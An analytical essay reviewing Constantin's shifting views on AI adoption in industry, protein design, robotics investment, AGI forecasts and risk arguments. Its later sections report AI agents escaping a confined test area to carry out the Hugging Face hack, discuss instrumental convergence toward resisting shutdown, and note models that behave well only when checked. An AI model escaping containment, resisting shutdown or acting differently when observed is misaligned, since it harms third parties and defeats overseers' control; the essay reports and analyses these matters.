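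The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, which covers a wider sample of work, consisting of paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and web design. Human judges count an AI's work as a success only if it is at least as good as what a professional delivered. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, when Fable 5 set the record. The choice of scale matters here too, because the success rate grew more than sixfold while the failure rate fell only from 97.5% to 83.9%. An investor may care about the growth in successes, but a client who needs a finished animation this week cares about how often the AI fails.

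In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, by which he means an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual work done on a computer. He adds that this leaves out dealing with the physical world and with other people, and therefore most actual jobs. Constantin knew those parts of work from her own employment.

### Why factory data is hard to use

*The Great Data Integration Schlep* describes what happens when someone tries to "use AI" in a factory. A model has to learn from a large dataset, and Constantin found that most manufacturers don't have one. Their lab notebooks may be on paper, and their quality reports may be scanned images that can't be searched. She had heard of a major aerospace manufacturer that kept its aircraft test results as scans of handwritten forms. Modern machines record a lot of data, but they often store it internally, where teams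 running other machines can't see it. Engineers typically track only a few of the variables.

Before any analysis can start, somebody has to:

1. obtain the data;
2. digitise whatever is on paper;
3. clean it, which means putting it into a standard and consistent form;
4. set up the computers that will store it and answer queries.

Obtaining the data mostly means persuading people. Chip makers fear industrial espionage and may keep a plant off the internet. One company required would-be suppliers to spend over a million dollars on a secure room before it had agreed to buy. Some employees worry that the new software will replace them or make them look bad, some departments don't want to share with a rival, and many people are busy. Constantin says that Palantir, where she worked in 2016 and 2017, employed at least a third of its staff to go to customers' sites, set up the software and negotiate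 for access. She doubts that anyone could automate this work.

Cleaning can also depend on facts that are not in the data, though it looks easier to automate. Two columns of identical numbers may be copies of one sensor's output, in which case an engineer can delete one, or they may come from two sensors that agreed only because a setting was switched off that day. Only somebody who knows the machine can tell which. A reader who worked in clinical research described a similar case, in which doctors running a trial insisted on recording "Investigator Decision" as a reason for stopping treatment, although the standard list has only "Physician Decision". Someone then has to match the two by hand, and small decisions like this can add thousands of hours to a study.

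Constantin concluded that AI would change industry only as fast as people could negotiate and learn, much as computers had. She did not think AI was overrated, and she expected the work to bring large benefits. Her evidence is first-hand but biased. By her own account, Palantir sold mainly to companies facing an existential threat, and such companies probably keep worse records and have worse office politics than most. On the other hand, a reader from a hedge fund still spent a lot of time cleaning data, even though the fund bought it in standardised form from specialist vendors.

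Some parts of the argument have also held up better than others. In 2024 Constantin found it quicker to write her own scripts than to ask ChatGPT or Claude to reformat a file. Coding is now among the things AI does best, as results on the Epoch tasks confirm, so routine cleaning is much less of an obstacle. Some readers expected this and thought large companies would have their data in order within a few years. But better coding doesn't help when nobody knows what a sensor was connected to or a manager won't release the records. One reader suggested giving an AI the same access as an employee. That would work in some companies, but another reader pointed out that banks want a named person to be accountable for each grant of access, so someone would have to be accountable for the AI's.

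One reader made the boldest objection, that a sufficiently capable AI would not need existing companies. It could learn from published research, build its own prediction tools, operate robots and develop new technology from scratch. The reader admitted that a small prototype would seldom change the world unless it could copy itself, as an engineered organism can. Within those limits the objection seems right. Constantin explains why established industry would adopt AI slowly, but she says little about a new firm that records everything in one format from its first day, though even that firm would have to find out whether its products work.

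### Experiments and the in vitro bet

That need for trial and error is the part of her old scepticism that Constantin kept in 2024. She argued that an AI has to master the physical world by interacting with it, because papers, manuals and diagrams leave out too much for it to invent things that work on the first try. A model trained only on digital data would therefore not invent molecular nanotechnology. She had AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, in mind when she bet that drugs would still go through in vitro tests, on cells or molecules outside a living body, before animal tests.

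OpenAI published a serious challenge to the broader claim in November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that general-purpose models designed proteins by reasoning and writing code, and that laboratory tests found evidence of binding to all five targets. Binding matters because many drugs work by attaching to a particular protein in the body. The Chinese news report 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) gives the counts:

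| What the models designed | Tested | Bound the target |
|---|---|---|
| Small new proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 (10.9%) |
| New binding loops for six nanobodies (small antibodies) | 182 | 128 (70%) |
| Altered fragments of five therapeutic antibodies | 272 | 179 (66%) |

In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes, and specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. The hit rate was below the 19% reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design model, although rates from separate experiments are only roughly comparable. The rates in the other two rows are higher because those designs started from antibodies that already worked, which made the problem easier. On MotifBench, a computer test of building proteins around a specified feature, 43.7% of designs from OpenAI's latest internal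 model met the requirements, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion, but no laboratory had yet confirmed that advantage.

Constantin's remark about the first try looks too strong if taken literally, because 35 of the 322 new proteins bound the first time anyone made them. 凤凰网 reports that, for one target, the model proposed a way for the two proteins to interact, then wrote code to explore shapes and amino-acid choices that would support it. Recorded knowledge evidently contains more usable information about molecules than she supposed. But much of that knowledge came from other people's experiments, and nobody knew which of the new proteins would bind until a laboratory tested them.

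Good design makes the experiment smaller. If designs succeed or fail independently and the hit rate is 10.9% for every target, a laboratory that tests twenty designs has about a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds (1 − 0.891²⁰ ≈ 0.90). A protein that binds is still a long way from being a drug. It may be toxic, break down too quickly or bind to other things as well, and each possibility needs its own tests.

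This evidence doesn't threaten Constantin's bet, because OpenAI's binding tests were in vitro experiments. But the bet is a poor test of the claim behind it. Testing a molecule in a dish costs much less than animal studies and clinical trials, so a sensible company would do it even if its model were right nine times in ten. Constantin could keep winning for decades while AI took over nearly all the design work. The number of molecules a laboratory has to make and test for each one that reaches patients would be a more revealing measure.

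Her claim doesn't require that people do the experiments. A reply in the discussion of the data essay accepted that an AI able to run its own experiments through robots could develop prototypes without any company's private data, and called that "potentially the whole game". The writer thought in 2024 that robots would be able to do biology that consists of pipetting watery solutions and photographing the results within a few years, but probably not everything a chemist does at the bench for some time, because the methods vary too much.

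## What Constantin changed her mind about, and what follows for forecasts and risk

Constantin changed her mind most clearly about robots. In 2023 she thought hardly anyone would pay to build robots that learn. By May 2024 investors were paying, and in *Rethinking AI* she wrote that she no longer stood by her essay on AI doom in its original form. She now thought "the way to bet" was that the industry would create genuine minds sooner or later.

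She kept the claim that an AI can master the physical world only by interacting with it, and still believed that no current model had the agency of a human or another mammal. She still wasn't worried, and still mostly sympathised more with AI developers than with activists who wanted regulation. But she withdrew her doubt that machine learning was on track to acquire the "special sauce" of human and animal intelligence. Her evidence is about who was getting money and what they wanted to build, and almost none of it concerns machine learning itself. She cites no benchmark, and the only product whose performance she discusses is Tesla's driving software.

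### Investors, engineers and dreamers

Constantin used to think that nobody would put serious resources into robots that learn, because chatbots and image generators were an easier business and were already making money. She argued that training robots in simulation had a poor record and that training them in the real world was expensive. A robot carrying its own AI chips could not compete on price with an ordinary industrial robot that follows a fixed program, and even ordinary robots were common only in electronics and car-making.

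Then Figure AI raised $675 million from investors including Jeff Bezos, Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. Skild reportedly raised close to $300 million for a robotics foundation model, which developers can adapt to many robots and tasks. Stanford AI researcher Fei-Fei Li was starting a company to work on spatial reasoning. Constantin says these developments made her feel "a little silly".

She had also misjudged the researchers. She had assumed that departing from the prevailing methods would ruin a researcher's career, so any real advance towards AGI would have to come from a rare maverick working for years without support. In the 2010s she had seen a division between engineers who talked about learning rates and dreamers who talked about AGI, and she had sympathised with Chollet's view that the people building the models did not share the dreams. But by 2024 Richard Sutton, who wrote the standard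 textbook on reinforcement learning, had cofounded an AGI company, and OpenAI's staff were chanting "Feel the AGI". Constantin writes that the chief executive led the chant, but press reports named Ilya Sutskever, then the chief scientist. That supports her point better, since he was one of the most accomplished researchers in the field.

Constantin's last assumption had been that anyone insightful enough to get beyond merely scaling up existing models would also see that superintelligence was a catastrophically bad idea, and would refuse to build it. But she had since met people who seemed both competent and insightful and who wanted to build it. The assumption was an odd reason not to worry, because she was taking for granted that success would be a disaster and relying on the most capable people to refuse the work.

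### The argument from selection effects

Constantin had seen many valuable things go undone. Nuclear power was not widespread, nobody was seriously pursuing molecular nanotechnology, and gene therapy had stalled for more than a decade. She concluded that people are too cliquish and lazy for us to expect something to happen just because it makes sense. In 2024 she still thought this about individuals, but she wrote that she had overlooked selection. When a great deal of money goes to whichever group builds the most powerful technology, the surviving groups tend to be effective, however conventional most people are.

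As an invented example, suppose that only one team in fifty would try an unfashionable approach, and that teams decide independently. With ten teams, the chance that at least one tries it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. With a hundred teams, it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%, even though the typical team is just as conventional. Money brings in more teams and lets the unusual ones keep going.

This is only the chance that somebody tries. The chance of success also depends on whether the approach can work with what people currently know, and the investment figures are weak evidence of that. If every team lacks the same idea, all of them can fail, even if there are a hundred. Starsky Robotics, Constantin's former employer, found investors for its self-driving trucks and still closed in 2020. At one point, Constantin concludes only that somebody with a halfway credible plan will get "an adequate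 chance to test that hypothesis". Her bet on genuine minds goes further, because it also requires one of the hypotheses to be right.

Some of her old examples also fit the new theory better than others. She makes an exception for "prohibition by force", and regulation might explain much of what happened to nuclear power and gene therapy. But no government banned molecular nanotechnology. Its absence suggests that a large eventual payoff isn't enough, and that investors also want products to sell along the way. AI companies have had such products since ChatGPT, so the argument is stronger for AI than as a general rule about markets. And because these companies now sell agents, they have a commercial reason to work on the ability Constantin thought was missing.

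Her Tesla example is weaker. Tesla relied on cameras alone, without lidar, which measures distance with lasers. Constantin saw this as the more ambitious course, since people drive by sight, and thought Tesla's lead in autonomy partly vindicated it, though she admitted that she no longer followed the industry closely. But in 2024 Tesla's system needed a driver ready to take over, while Waymo's cars, which use lidar, were already carrying paying passengers without a driver. Tesla's history shows that a company can fund a harder method, but as of 2024 it didn't show that the harder method was winning.

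Learning robots have since done some useful work. Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had spent eleven months at a BMW plant in South Carolina, where they loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding. Investors had valued the company at $39 billion two months earlier. The prediction that nobody would try was therefore wrong, but it is still unclear whether such robots can compete on price, because car factories already use ordinary robots for jobs like this. One reader of *Rethinking AI* pointed to a more striking machine, a modified F-16 that an AI flew in mock dogfights against human pilots, with a person on board who could take over. But an air force will pay for performance that a factory could not afford, so the F-16 doesn't show whether learning robots can compete on price in factories.

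### Forecasts of different events

Whether anyone can build AGI, when they will do it, and whether it would be dangerous are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. In 2023 Constantin based her view of the danger on timing. She thought that dangerous AI needed agency and that agency was far off, so there was little to fear yet. *Rethinking AI* says that somebody will probably build AGI, but it gives no date and doesn't settle whether AGI would be dangerous. The selection argument weakens her reasons for expecting a long delay, but it doesn't show how long the remaining work will take.

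A reader of the essay reported being able to hold a conversation and answer simple questions when half asleep, but not to do any mathematics or remember anything afterwards. The reader supposed that LLMs were roughly an artificial version of that part of the mind, already superhuman in its narrow domain, and that a breakthrough in agency would lead to superhuman AGI in less than five years. The comparison now fits poorly, because current models are very good at mathematics. The forecast can't yet be scored, because the five years begin with a breakthrough that the reader doesn't define.

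Much more specific forecasts are available now. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, gives separate forecasts for two events. They look very different beside Constantin's:

| Event | Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI can replace the best human AI researchers | AI Futures Project, 2026 | Likely in 2027 |
| AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | AI Futures Project, 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
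| AGI with agency | Constantin, 2023 | More than ten years away |
| Minds "fully intelligent in every sense that we are" | Constantin, 2024 | Sooner or later |

The forecasts in the top two rows come from the same people looking at the same evidence, and have the same deadline, the end of 2027. Only the event differs, yet one forecast is "likely" and the other is closer to even odds. Both events concern performance, so an AI could bring them about without any lasting goal of its own, and it would then still fall short of Constantin's standard.

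The AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts sharply. Before the update, the author with the shortest forecast gave AI of the first kind a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The main evidence for the change is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. The forecast assumes nobody deliberately slows development by much, which resembles Constantin's exception for prohibition.

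Replacing AI researchers would lead quickly to the second event if faster research improved every ability. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automating AI research isn't sufficient for superintelligence, though he warns readers to expect bombastic claims. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people aim at it. Automated researchers get the quickest feedback on tasks that a computer can score, so they might build successors that are far better at those tasks and only slightly better at everything else. How much skill carries over from the scored tasks to the others is an empirical question, and probably the main reason short and long forecasts differ for the broader kinds of AGI.

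Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a related point in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also from November 2026. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable results and on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly and take the automation of AI research seriously, without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. But they think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on capability.

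That last claim is about yet another event. A laboratory could automate its research in 2027 while an aircraft manufacturer still stored its test results as scanned forms. The AI Futures Project would then be right about the laboratory, and Kapoor and his colleagues would be right about the manufacturer. Their views would conflict if AI that outperformed every expert could get around slow organisations by starting its own firms, or by persuading people much faster than human negotiators do. Constantin's account of factories is evidence that existing companies will adopt AI slowly, but it doesn't help predict when the first automated AI researcher will arrive.

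A bet can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance that AI will be able to do nine-tenths of office jobs by the end of 2027. A sceptic offers to pay her $3,000 if office employment has collapsed by then, and she would pay $1,000 if it hasn't. If employment would collapse by then exactly when AI gained that ability, the bet would be fair, since 0.25 × 3,000 − 0.75 × 1,000 = 0. But she may think employers would react in time in only one in five such cases. She would then give collapse a 5% chance and expect to lose $800 on the bet, so she could turn it down without giving up her forecast.

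### Goals incompatible with human life

Until shortly before she wrote *Rethinking AI*, Constantin had some sympathy with the view that speculating about superintelligent machines was as futile as theology. Once she expected such machines to exist, she thought the speculation was worth attempting. She reasoned that if anyone could know in advance whether AGI would be a disaster, they would have to work it out a priori, which is usually less trustworthy than reasoning from plenty of evidence. She also thought there might not be enough information to do more than guess. She listed three topics she wanted to think about, and said she would need to read a lot before she had a solid opinion on any of them.

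One was whether a nonhuman mind would be likely to have goals incompatible with human life. The case for thinking so is that an AI with almost any goal, malicious or not, would be more likely to achieve it with more energy, materials and computing power, and less likely to if somebody switched it off. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, because very different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones. People need some of the same resources and control the switch. Since only a small share of possible goals include human welfare, the argument goes, an AI powerful enough to take what it needed would probably leave people worse off.

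The weak step is the word "probably", because we can't work out the chance that a company will build an AI with one of these goals by counting the goals people could describe, just as we can't work out the chance that a builder will produce a heap by counting the possible arrangements of bricks. Developers train AI on human writing and then reward it for helping people. But they can't yet reliably tell what goals a model has, the way a builder can check that a wall is straight. The argument also applies only to agents, which is why Constantin's doubts about agency had reassured her.

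In a footnote, Constantin broadens "human life" to include any successors that we would value as much as our own distant, culturally alien descendants. She remarks that a modern Western-educated person can sympathise more easily with a Star Trek android than with Genghis Khan. The broader definition counts more outcomes as good, though this would be little comfort to people alive at the time if the successors got rid of them.

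### Minds with one fixed goal

Many stories of AI disaster involve what Constantin calls a "wrapper-mind", an AI that uses all its intelligence to serve one fixed utility function. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, and the AI tries to make that number as high as possible. Constantin asked whether an AI with a rigid function that left no room for people would be ineffective in the real world because of that rigidity.

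This argument has some merit, because people who manage complicated things constantly revise their aims. A hospital director who cared only about shorter waiting lists could refuse to put patients on them, and the hospital would soon be useless. If an AI's goal were fixed in old concepts, it might also stop making sense, as a jeweller's definition of gold could. If competence in an open world depends on being able to reconsider one's aims, the AI least able to reconsider its goal would be among the least capable.

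But a fixed goal can be pursued with very flexible methods. A chess program always aims for checkmate, but will give up its queen to get it. A company that aims only for profit can switch from selling paper to selling phones. And an AI intelligent enough to predict that a crude approach to its goal will fail has a reason to try a less crude one. Even if wrapper-minds turned out to be hopeless, other kinds of AI could still be dangerous. People have many changeable goals, and they have driven other species to extinction, mostly because they wanted land and food.

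### What markets and training select for

Constantin's remaining question applies her argument about industry to safety. If competition selects for effective technology, it may also select for friendly technology. She compared this process to evolution, with everyone who trains, buys and uses AI shaping it as natural selection shaped the human brain. Customers don't want an assistant that deletes their files, and developers retrain or withdraw models that misbehave. People bred dogs from wolves in much the same way. They kept the animals they could live with, though they didn't understand the wolf's brain.

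However, selection can only act on what the selectors notice. A trustworthy model will pass the same test as one that behaves well only because someone is checking. Buyers also have little reason to care about harm to strangers, so competition can favour a product that serves its customers very well at other people's expense.

Lepore (2026), in *Is A.I. Above the Law?*, describes how hundreds of AI agents cooperated in a much-discussed attack in the summer of 2026, known as the Hugging Face hack after the platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had given each agent a task and confined them all to a test area without direct internet access. They got out and did what would probably have been a felony had they been human. Because OpenAI set the tasks, the escape alone doesn't show that the agents had lasting goals of their own, which was Constantin's test in 2024. But it does show that agents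 can harm a third party before there are any customers to complain.

Constantin wrote about such escapes herself in the autumn of 2026, in a post about legal responsibility for attacks by experimental agents. She assumed her readers already knew about them, and mentioned incidents involving DSEWiki and RubyGems as well as Hugging Face. She had Claude do most of the research and invited legal experts to correct her.

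Some specialists doubt that existing law gives developers enough reason to prevent these attacks. Ryan Calo, co-director of the Tech Policy Lab at the University of Washington, thinks a criminal case over the summer's attack would be unlikely to succeed. According to Tech Policy Lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026), he thinks the company or individual would have to be at least reckless for a case to succeed. Recklessness may be hard to prove for a first escape, but it should get easier with each one, since developers who have read about earlier escapes have more reason to expect another.

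Under civil liability, victims can sue for damages without proving a crime. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) proposes three changes to make AI companies liable for what their systems do and for catastrophic risks. Liability can give companies a financial reason to take precautions. Suppose a precaution costs a company $10 million and would prevent $50 million of expected harm to outsiders. If the company expects to pay for only a tenth of that harm, the precaution saves it $5 million, which is less than the precaution costs. If it expects to pay for all of the harm, the precaution saves it $50 million, and competition starts to favour the firms that take it.

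That incentive weakens as the possible harm grows, because no court can collect more than a company and its insurers have. A firm worth $100 billion loses the same amount whether its AI does $100 billion of damage or $1 trillion. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan put more weight on preparing the rest of society. They want institutions to reform, and they say the most neglected defence against AI risks is society's resilience, meaning its capacity to withstand and recover from attacks and failures.
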